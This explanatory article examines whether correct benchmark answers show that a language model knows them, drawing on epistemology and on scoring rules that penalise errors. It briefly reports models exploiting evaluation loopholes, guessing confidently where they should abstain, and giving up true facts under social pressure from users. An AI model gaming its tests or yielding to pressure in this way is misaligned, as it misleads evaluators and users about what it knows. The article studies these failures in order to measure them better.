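# Does a language model know its answers? How evaluations mistake correct answers for knowledge

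## How language models are tested, and why a correct answer can mislead

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, write code and work through problems. To find out what a model knows, researchers mostly test it the way schools test students, by asking it questions and counting its correct answers.

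Teachers also know the weakness of this method. A pupil can get a question right by knowing the answer, guessing, or spotting a clue in the wording, and the mark is the same in each case. The teacher at least has some idea of how people guess and what they tend to remember. A language model produces its answers by a quite different process, so it helps to begin with that process.

### How a model produces an answer

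*Introduction to Large Language Models*, Jiang's (2026) lecture slides from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a language model as a program that predicts language and whose behaviour is stored in billions of learned numbers called parameters. The model predicts text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words.

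The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In Jiang's example the text is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, with the remaining 0.29 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

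Whoever runs the model can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so "mat" goes from about twice as probable as "floor" to nearly five times as probable. At zero it should pick the most probable token every time, although Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even then. "The model's answer" is therefore a slightly loose phrase, because a tester usually has only one draw from a range of possible answers.

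A language model learns facts through training. Developers have it predict each next token in an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters so that the actual next token becomes more probable. To get good at this, the model has to learn a lot about the world, since "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris" far more often than with anything else. Nobody enters the facts one by one, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in the training text aren't labeled true or false. Training instills facts and common phrases in the same way, by making certain next tokens more likely. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and answer questions.

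Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, though the person asking often doesn't see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this text a chain of thought and illustrates it with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A system without the reasoning step answers "sugar cube" and fluently explains why a sugar cube fits. A reasoning system tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the coffee bean. The model generates a chain of thought the same way it generates other text, by sampling tokens, each of which becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

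### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for grading the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and distinguished what a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric that stand in for it. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the right one.

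The answer key lists the answers that count as correct. The grader, which can be a few lines of code, a person or another language model, compares the model's answer with the key. Accuracy, the figure usually given in headlines, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

Some question formats are easier to grade than others. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks one of several given answers, so the grader only has to compare letters. The best-known multiple-choice test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). The journalist Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes it as some 16,000 questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to law. Leading models score above 90% on it. A drawback of multiple choice is that with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

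In a free-answer question, the model has to produce the answer itself. Test designers tend to pick questions with one short, indisputable answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, describes a set of factual questions whose answers are names, numbers or specific terms. Its designers avoided yes-or-no questions because a model can guess the answers. Free answers are much harder to guess, but they are also much harder to grade because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Exact matching would reject "She was Swedish by birth" if the key has "Sweden". Even so, 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 17% used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Their sample ends in 2024, and model judges are now common for short factual questions. These judges can be quite consistent. *Empty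 Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared two judges built on different models over 4,160 responses and found that they gave the same grade on 98.2% of them, though this agreement doesn't show that the grades were correct.

A judge typically grades free-form answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on building new information into a model's parameters, includes grading instructions that classify "I don't know", refusals and answers too vague to state a fact as not attempted. Plain accuracy counts only correct answers, so it treats an abstention, a response that declines to answer, the same as an error.

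Graders discard other information even earlier, before anyone computes the score. The instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tell the judge to ignore any explanation that comes with an answer and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, gives its judge examples of answers that should get full marks on a question about Barack Obama's children. One of them names Malia and Sasha but adds that the speaker is not sure and would have to double-check. These instructions are sensible for grading answers alone, and giving points for a confident tone would be worse, but they remove any sign of how the model came by its answer.

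### Four routes to "Sweden"

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Astrid Lindgren was born in". Lindgren, the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, was born in Sweden. If a model completes the sentence with "Sweden", the grader marks the answer correct because it matches the answer key. The model could have produced this answer in at least four ways.

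The model may recall the fact because its training text mentioned Lindgren's birthplace often enough for its parameters to connect the writer with the country. That connection would hold just as well if Lindgren had written under the name Jane Smith.

A model may infer Astrid Lindgren's country from her name. "Astrid" and "Lindgren" both look Scandinavian, and people with such names are mostly Swedish in the training text, so the model can give "Sweden" a high probability without any information about the writer. It would give the same answer with the same confidence for an invented Astrid Lundgren.

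The model may guess. When it does, it has no information about the answer except that it should be a country, so its probabilities are spread thinly over many countries, and the draw happens to land on the right one. The next draw might produce Portugal. If all countries were equally likely, the model would be right about once in 195 attempts, since there are roughly 195 countries in the world.

A model can answer by elimination only when the question lists options. Suppose the options are Sweden, Peru, Thailand and Kenya, and the model has learned only that Lindgren's books are European. It can rule out the other three because none of them is in Europe, and so choose Sweden without having learned to connect Lindgren with it.

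All four earn one point. In a real model the routes are surely less distinct, since a faint memory and a suggestive surname can both raise the probability of the same token. It is also not obvious that only recall should count as knowledge. People often infer a birthplace from a name, which is reasonable, and philosophers have argued for decades about which kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. Whether or not we call it knowledge, the route matters because of how people use scores.

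### What a score is for

People use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on other questions, since the answers to the benchmark's own questions are already known. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because the test questions are only a sample from that universe.

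The four routes lead to different forecasts for other people, such as the actor Scarlett Johansson, who has a Swedish surname but was born in New York, and the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović, who has a Bosnian surname but was born in Malmö, Sweden.

| Route to "Sweden" for Lindgren | Johansson's country of birth, free answer | Ibrahimović's country of birth, free answer | Lindgren again, with Norway, Denmark and Finland as the other options |
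|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right if the model has also stored this fact | Right if the model has also stored this fact | Right |
| Inference from the name | Wrong | Wrong | Probably right |
| Random guess | Almost always wrong | Almost always wrong | Right one time in four |
| Elimination of non-European countries | No options to eliminate | No options to eliminate | Right one time in four |

Even if a model recalls one fact, it may not recall another. Its recall is evidence that it will get the same fact right in other settings, and weaker evidence that it will recall facts about people who appear in the training text as often as Lindgren does.

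Guessing is the more manageable problem over a whole benchmark because its effect is predictable. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 40 can expect to get 10 of those right and score 70. It would gain about ten undeserved points again on the next test of the same kind. But when somebody asks the same questions without options, as users normally do, the score drops to about 60.

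Inference from names does not average out like that. Suppose a benchmark asks for the birthplaces of a hundred famous Swedes, all with Swedish-sounding names. A model that has stored every birthplace scores 100, and so does a model that has learned only what Swedish names look like. If the hundred were instead equally famous Americans of Swedish descent, the second model would score zero. No margin of error on the first score would show this. NIST's wider margin accounts for chance in which questions were drawn from a universe of similar ones, but here every question in that universe contains the same clue. Whether the margin reflects the problem depends on which questions count as similar, and statistics cannot settle that.

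Bean and colleagues give a less artificial example. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses these problems will poorly predict performance on problems with larger numbers, however many it includes from the AIME.

How often this happens in practice varies with the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. The report attributes this gap mainly to tests leaving out much of the complexity of real tasks, a problem that would remain even if every correct answer came from solid knowledge.

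### Two ways for a test to go wrong

The errors described so far credit a model with knowledge it lacks, but tests also fail models that do have the knowledge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can exploit loopholes to score highly without solving the task, and that evaluators can underestimate abilities a model does not display under default settings. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

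The Lindgren sentence shows how easily the second error happens. "Astrid Lindgren was born in" has several true continuations. An exact-match grader with "Sweden" in its key will fail a model that produces "Vimmerby", the town, or "1907", the year, though that model may well know more about Lindgren than one that produces "Sweden". Sampling can cause the same error. If "Sweden" has a probability of 0.8, one run in five will produce something else, which is one reason the network advises evaluators to run each question several times. Formatting rules can also interfere. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks require answers in a specific structured format, which can itself be difficult to produce. Sometimes the model fails to retrieve a fact that is stored in its parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes such facts from those that were never stored, and identifies retrieval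 as the bottleneck.

The two errors can also cancel out in the overall score. If a test wrongly credits a model with ten answers out of a hundred and wrongly fails it on ten others, the accuracy is correct even though twenty of the individual verdicts are wrong. That may be tolerable for ranking models, but it is much less so for deciding whether to trust a model on a particular subject.

Reducing one error often increases the other. If a test designer removes the options from the Lindgren question, a model can no longer arrive at "Sweden" by ruling out "Peru." But it can now answer "Vimmerby" or "1907," and somebody has to decide whether to count those answers as correct.

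## Definitions of knowledge and the test each one implies

Even with a perfect answer key, we would still face the harder question of what a model must do, beyond matching the key, to count as knowing an answer.

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes a "lightweight" sense of "know" that requires only a true belief. If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we would naturally count everyone who writes "Vienna", however they arrived at it. A benchmark that checks only whether answers match the key tests for knowledge in roughly this sense. But people also use the word to decide whom to trust, and the philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that the concept of knowledge exists to identify reliable informants. A student who chose Vienna over Salzburg by tossing a coin gave the right answer but is not a reliable person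 to ask about other capitals.

### Lucky guesses and Gettier's cases

Philosophers often call this the traditional definition of knowledge: a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person has a justification for believing it. The encyclopedia motivates this definition with the case of William, who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but hardly anyone would say that he knew it would. The definition gives the right verdict because William had no justification for his belief.

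Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a justified belief can be true by luck. Gettier assumes that people can be justified in believing something false, and that anyone justified in holding a belief is also justified in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but those grounds concern Jones. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at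 random. Jones is driving a rented car and doesn't own a Ford, but Smith's conclusion is still true because Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

A language model could be in much the same position. Suppose a usually accurate reference work in its training text said that Astrid Lindgren was born in Stockholm, having confused her with another writer who was born there, and the model inferred that Lindgren was born in Sweden. The answer would match the answer key, but the model would have based it on the other writer's birthplace.

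Requiring that a belief not rest on a falsehood resolves both of Gettier's cases but not a later one, in which Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. He didn't deduce this from a falsehood and his eyesight is fine, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at the next building instead. Most philosophers conclude that he doesn't know it is a barn.

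### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text first published in 1981, drops justification and asks how the belief would vary with the facts. On this account S knows that p when four conditions hold:

1. The proposition p is true.
2. S believes it.
3. S would not believe p if p were false.
4. S would believe p if p were true.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity. It concerns only what would have happened if p were false, so far-fetched possibilities such as an all-deceiving demon usually don't count. Nozick applies it to a version of Gettier's Ford case. If nobody in the office owned a Ford, the misleading evidence about one colleague would still exist, and the believer would still think that someone there owned one.

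The fourth condition requires S to believe p not only in the actual situation but also in slightly different ones where p is still true. Nozick borrows an example from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick says this person does not know that the dictator was killed, because he would have changed his mind like everyone else if he had seen the denials.

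Sensitivity distinguishes two of the ways a model can arrive at "Sweden". Lindgren took her surname from her husband. If she had been born in Oslo and married the same man, the training text would presumably have given Norway as her birthplace. A model that recalls the fact would then answer "Norway", while one that relies on the name would still answer "Sweden".

Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement because it also excludes ordinary knowledge. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) gives the example of Ernie, who drops a bag down the rubbish chute of a block of flats and believes a few minutes later that it has reached the basement. Surely he knows this, but he would believe the same thing if the bag had got stuck on the third floor.

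Sensitivity also conflicts with closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that it implies another, you know the other thing too. Nozick accepts the conflict. By his account, he knows that he is sitting in Jerusalem and that this implies he isn't floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while scientists feed him experiences. But he doesn't know that he isn't in the tank, because if he were, he would still believe that he wasn't. Many philosophers find this combination too strange to accept.

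### Safety

In 1999, Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, called safety. In Pritchard's wording, if S knows that p, then S's true belief "could not have easily been false". Ernie's belief passes as long as the chute has no snag that could easily have caught the bag. Henry's fails because he could easily have looked at a façade. A model's correct answer is lucky, and in effect unsafe, if the model could easily have got it wrong given how it arrived at it.

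For Pritchard, something could "easily" have happened if very little would have had to change for it to happen, even if it was improbable. He illustrates this with Lottie, who holds a lottery ticket and, before hearing the result, concludes from the long odds that it has lost. She is right, but she doesn't know it yet. If she reads the numbers in a reliable newspaper, she does know, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. Pritchard's explanation is that her ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a reliable newspaper would not easily have printed the wrong numbers. Some people will find this notion of closeness too imprecise to use, and testers can't measure it directly, but they can measure how often a model errs as a substitute.

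In another of Pritchard's cases, Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces numbers at random, and it happens to show 156. Since 12 × 13 is necessarily 156, her belief could not have been false. Pritchard therefore applies safety to the way Mathema forms beliefs, including beliefs about other propositions. Her method fails this test because the calculator could easily have shown 149, and she would have believed that.

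For language models, this means asking neighbouring questions as well as repeating the original one. A model that infers birthplaces from surnames may answer "Sweden" for Lindgren every time. Its method goes wrong only on other questions, such as where Scarlett Johansson was born.

### Intellectual virtue

A belief can be perfectly safe and still not be knowledge. Pritchard imagines a man called Temp, who reads the room temperature off a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature cannot be wrong, but that is because of the hidden person's adjustments and not because of any ability of his own.

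Sosa answers that knowledge is success that comes from skill. The encyclopedia describes his comparison with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if the archer shoots skilfully. It can be both and still hit by luck, if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only when it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and he treats knowledge as apt belief. Linda Zagzebski holds a related view but puts more weight on character and motive. The encyclopedia entry *Virtue Epistemology* gives her 1996 definition of knowledge as "true belief arising out of acts of intellectual virtue".

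These accounts handle the cases of Smith and Temp, but Henry's is harder because he does recognise a barn by looking at it. Sosa accepts that Henry knows it is a barn, while Pritchard thinks he doesn't and concludes that knowledge needs both safety and ability.

Zagzebski also gives a reason to doubt that adding conditions to justified true belief will ever be enough for knowledge. If a false belief can meet the added condition, one can describe a justified false belief that meets it, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. The result looks like another Gettier case. If she is right, a model could pass many separate tests and still get a particular answer right by luck, though each test it passes makes that less likely.

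### Five definitions adapted to language models

Language model researchers have mostly used a much looser standard. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies credit a model with a fact if it fills in one blank correctly, even though the same model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg". To improve on this, the paper translates five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on a model M and a proposition p.

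| Name | Philosopher cited | M knows p if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | Crispin Sartwell | p is true and M believes⁺ p |
| j-knowledge (justification) | Robert Nozick | p is true, M believes p, and M or its inference to p is partially interpretable |
| g-knowledge (*sui generis*, "of its own kind") | Timothy Williamson | M's knowledge bank includes p |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | Linda Zagzebski | p is true, M believes p, and truthfulness alone motivates the cause of that belief |
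| p-knowledge (prediction) | J. L. Austin | M probably tb-knows p, and probably tb-knows the relevant propositions q that believing p commits it to |

In these definitions a model believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives, so "Sweden" has to stand out from "Norway" and "Peru". Believing⁺ takes more:

1. M believes p.
2. M believes every q that p implies.
3. M believes no q that implies not-p.

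The second requirement applies closure to belief. It is so strict that no person believes⁺ anything either, because any statement implies endlessly many others. Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of implications. Their p-knowledge is less strict, since the model only has to get the relevant implications right with high probability. They give 0.95 as an example threshold.

The table credits some philosophers with views they did not hold. Nozick, for example, used a Gettier case to argue against defining knowledge as justified true belief, the definition the table gives him. The paper also describes Gettier, writing in 1963, as challenging Nozick's definition, which gets the history backwards. The mistake matters because the five definitions leave out sensitivity, the condition Nozick did propose. They also leave out safety, so the list lacks both of the conditions that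 philosophers designed specifically to exclude luck.

The match with Williamson is also poor. In the encyclopedia's account, Williamson denies that knowledge can be broken down into simpler parts, but holds that only truths can be known. The formal condition for g-knowledge does not mention truth, and on its most extreme reading a model knows whatever it outputs. Fierro and colleagues advise against using it. Their use of Sartwell is better supported. In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, Zagzebski (2003) cites him as an exception to the nearly universal view that knowledge is better than true belief.

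### Does Llama 3 know that platypuses are mammals?

Fierro and colleagues apply the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They use "Platypuses are mammals" as the proposition p and have the model pick the most probable token at every step.

The model answers that platypuses are mammals (p) and that they have fur, which p implies. It also answers that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues combine these last two answers into "Platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not", which implies that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore believes something that contradicts p, so it does not tb-know p.

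The model meets two other definitions of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues ask it for a step-by-step explanation, it lists the features of mammals, finds several of them in platypuses and adds that platypuses are monotremes, which are mammals that lay eggs. They accept this as a justification, so the model j-knows p. They also conclude that it p-knows p, because "mammals do not lay eggs" holds in most cases and p-knowledge allows occasional failures.

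The failure on tb-knowledge is doubtful. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can mean that no mammal ever does, but it is more naturally read as a generalisation with exceptions, just as "birds fly" allows for penguins. On that reading the model's answers are consistent, and its explanation supports this reading by describing live birth as typical of "most other mammals". However, when asked what a mammal is, the model listed live birth as a key characteristic and mentioned no exceptions, which is some evidence for the stricter reading. A better test would be to ask whether any mammal lays eggs, because answering no would contradict the model's other answers.

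The model's pass on j-knowledge is also doubtful. In one step of its explanation, the model wrote that a platypus's hair is "not very visible", but thick fur covers most of the animal. Fierro and colleagues warn that someone has to verify such steps. The model also wrote the explanation in reply to a separate prompt, so the explanation may have had little to do with the original "yes".

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

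Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether models could have knowledge in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The rest were undecided, found the question unclear or gave some other answer.

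The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it. Among computer scientists, 57% agreed with it, and the same share agreed with justified true belief. The two groups differed more over plain true belief, which about half the computer scientists accepted and about half the philosophers rejected. Philosophers also tended to reject p-knowledge, although Fierro and colleagues consider it the closest to how researchers test models in practice. The wording may be part of the reason, because the survey described p-knowledge as "useful" and left out closure.

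These are small groups of volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists. With about 38 computer scientists, one changed answer moves a percentage by nearly three points. The survey also dates from 2024, and opinions may well have shifted as models improved.

### Can a language model know anything?

Some philosophers think these definitions don't apply to language models. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that models do not think. If a model did think, they say, it would draw conclusions about the world from premises about statistical patterns in words, and those premises don't support such conclusions. Nearly all its inferences would be bad, and in their view we shouldn't call something that irrational a thinker.

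Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong still accepts that the pupil made one. But Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager suspect that models, if they think at all, think only by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. If so, models would have serious difficulty meeting a definition of knowledge that requires reasons. This matters less if a reliable process is enough, as Fred Dretske held. He wanted a definition that could include frogs and rats, which presumably don't justify their beliefs.

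Another argument is that a model with some ability should succeed on every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails on one of them, its earlier successes probably have another explanation. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) agrees that such failures are evidence against an ability, but points out that a model can have an ability without always showing it. For example, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. Similarly, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. This reply works well for isolated failures but is less convincing when a model fails on most variations of a question.

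Grzankowski and colleagues also consider attempts to explain away a model's apparent beliefs by appealing to how its behavior arose. They find neither kind of argument decisive. They think it is reasonable to talk of models knowing and believing things in the everyday sense unless there is specific evidence against it, because such states need not involve much, but they are more cautious about consciousness.

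Language models can be pressured into giving up what they appear to believe. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five basic facts, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used only social pressure and general scepticism, and offered no evidence against the facts. In one approach, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then insisted that the capital was Barcelona. Some of the October models gave in. The newer models tended to hold out longer, but still abandoned or suspended the facts in some conversations.

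Such a model resembles the man who missed the newspapers' denials, in that it gives the right answer only because nobody has yet pressed it to change that answer. How much this counts against knowledge depends on how easily that kind of pressure could arise in conversation. Sokol and colleagues searched for conversations that would make a model abandon the right answer, but did not measure how often ordinary conversations do. A model may also go along with a user while its internal states still favour Madrid. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these facts do not work as core beliefs for the models, which leaves open whether the models believe them in some weaker way.

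### A test for each condition

Testers don't have to settle this debate first, because they can check whether a model still answers "Sweden" to a reworded question, whatever they call the state behind the answer. Each condition suggests a test of this kind, though some tests match their condition only loosely. Sensitivity, for instance, concerns what a model would answer if the same fact were different. Testers can't change where Lindgren was born, so they change the question instead. In arithmetic, where the facts could not have been different, changing the question comes closer to testing Pritchard's version of safety.

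| Condition | Test | What can mislead the tester | Section with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: the model could not easily have been wrong | Resample the answer, rephrase the question and try neighbouring questions | A model can repeat the same lucky answer every time if the questions are too alike | "Testing an answer by rephrasing, implication and use" |
| Sensitivity: if the answer were different, the model would not still give this one | Alter the question so that a different answer is correct | The altered question may simply be harder | "Answers remembered from training or looked up during the test" |
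| Closure: the model also accepts what its answer implies | Ask implied questions | A generalisation with exceptions can look like a contradiction | "Testing an answer by rephrasing, implication and use" |
| Justification: the model has good grounds for the answer | Check each step of its reasoning | The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer | "Correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning" |
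| Virtue: the answer is right because of an ability | Inspect the model's internal mechanism for signs of recall or guessing | Researchers have no agreed way to recognise an intellectual virtue in a model | "Confidence and internal states as evidence of knowledge" |

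## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Guessing is easier to quantify than any other way of being right without knowing. Test designers also have the most control over it, because they set the penalty for a wrong answer, and most benchmarks deduct nothing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero, and the same when p is zero.

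Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove a general version of this in the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. They released the paper in September 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Their proof, which they rightly call trivial, works even if the model has no information about which answer is right, as long as it assumes that one of a finite number of possible responses is. By the model's estimate, at least one response must then have a greater than zero chance of being right, so that response has a higher expected score than abstaining.

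"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. A model that picks dates at random will be right about once in 365 attempts. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses a thousand unknown birthdays can expect to earn nearly three points while making about 997 false statements. A model that says "I don't know" every time earns nothing and ranks below it.

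OpenAI gives a real example from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which *SimpleQA Verified* builds.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has the higher accuracy by two percentage points. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The two models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the table how many of o4-mini's correct answers were guesses. The table does show that accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions in the other three quarters of the responses.

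### Correcting a score for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a tester can estimate how much of a score comes from guessing. The model from the first section knew the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, guessed the other 40 and scored 70. The tester sees only the 70 and has to estimate from it how many answers the model knew.

Let k be the share of questions the model knows, C the number of options and A the accuracy. The model gets all the known questions right and one in C of the rest:

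A = k + (1 − k)/C

Solving for k gives the classical correction for guessing:

k = (A − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

With A = 0.70 and C = 4, this is 0.45 divided by 0.75, or 0.60. So ten of the 70 correct answers, or one in seven, were guesses. In general, the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses is (1 − A) / (A(C − 1)), which falls quickly as accuracy or the number of options rises.

| Accuracy | Options | Estimated share known | Lucky share of correct answers |
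|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 40% | 3 in 7 |
| 70% | 4 | 60% | 1 in 7 |
| 70% | 10 | 67% | 1 in 21 |
| 90% | 4 | 87% | 1 in 27 |

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks an option completely at random, but neither people nor models behave that way. Suppose a model can rule out two of the four options on every question but can never decide between the remaining two. It will score 50%, and the correction will credit it with knowing a third of the answers, when it doesn't fully know any of them. Misconceptions cause the opposite error. If a model knows 70 answers and falls for a tempting wrong option on the other 30, the correction lowers its score from 70 to 60, although it knew all 70. Clues in the options can also make a guess better than random ("Multiple-choice questions that can be answered without the knowledge they test").

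The correction also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Because k rises whenever A rises, the models stay in the same order, and a model that guesses still scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains. The formula doesn't work for free-answer questions, where nobody knows how many answers the model was choosing between.

### Making errors cost something

To change the incentive, a tester has to take points away for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention zero and an error costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero exactly when

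p > L/(1 + L)

This threshold is usually written t. A penalty of 1 means that a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. To set a particular threshold, the tester turns the formula round and charges L = t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

In 1970, long before language models, Chow analysed the trade-off in pattern recognition between making errors and rejecting inputs as too uncertain. The best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Exam boards have applied the same idea to people by penalising errors or, equivalently, giving partial credit for blanks, and telling candidates so in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE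 entrance exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests as examples.

One natural penalty for a wrong answer is 1/(C − 1), or a third of a point on a four-option test. A blind guess then earns nothing on average, because it has a one-in-four chance of gaining a point and a three-in-four chance of losing a third of a point. If a model answers every question, its average score under this penalty is exactly k, the same value the classical correction calculates after the test. However, the threshold for answering is only 1/C, so a candidate who can eliminate one of the four options, and therefore has a one-in-three chance of being right, should still guess.

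Stronger penalties can change how models rank. On SimpleQA, any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51, both worse than the zero that a program would earn by printing "I don't know" every time. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), a model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer must be higher than t for the model to beat that program.

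Different papers write the rule on different scales, so their scores can be hard to compare. Terven and colleagues give 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for an error and zero for an abstention. The *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' proposal gives 1 for a correct answer, zero for an error and t for an abstention. All of these lead to the same decisions, because one can convert each into the others by multiplying every score by the same number and adding a constant. But on the last scale, a program that always abstains scores 0.9 at a threshold of 0.9, which readers could mistake for an excellent result if they don't know that it answered nothing.

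A penalty only discourages guesses below the confidence threshold. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of a hundred questions and the penalty is 1 point, it should answer all of them to maximize its expected score. It will get about 60 right, but each of those answers could easily have been wrong. Similarly, a model that infers Lindgren's birthplace from her surname and is 95% sure should answer "Sweden" even when an error loses nine points.

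### Why models have false answers to give

The scoring rule explains why a model guesses instead of abstaining, but not why it lacks the right answer or fails to detect that it lacks one. Kalai and colleagues trace this to pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. They show that a model would make errors even if every statement in its training text were true.

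Their proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In this imaginary test, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text, and half are plausible errors, each equally likely to be picked. Any language model can take the test. It counts as judging a statement valid if its probability of producing that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

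Kalai and colleagues then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

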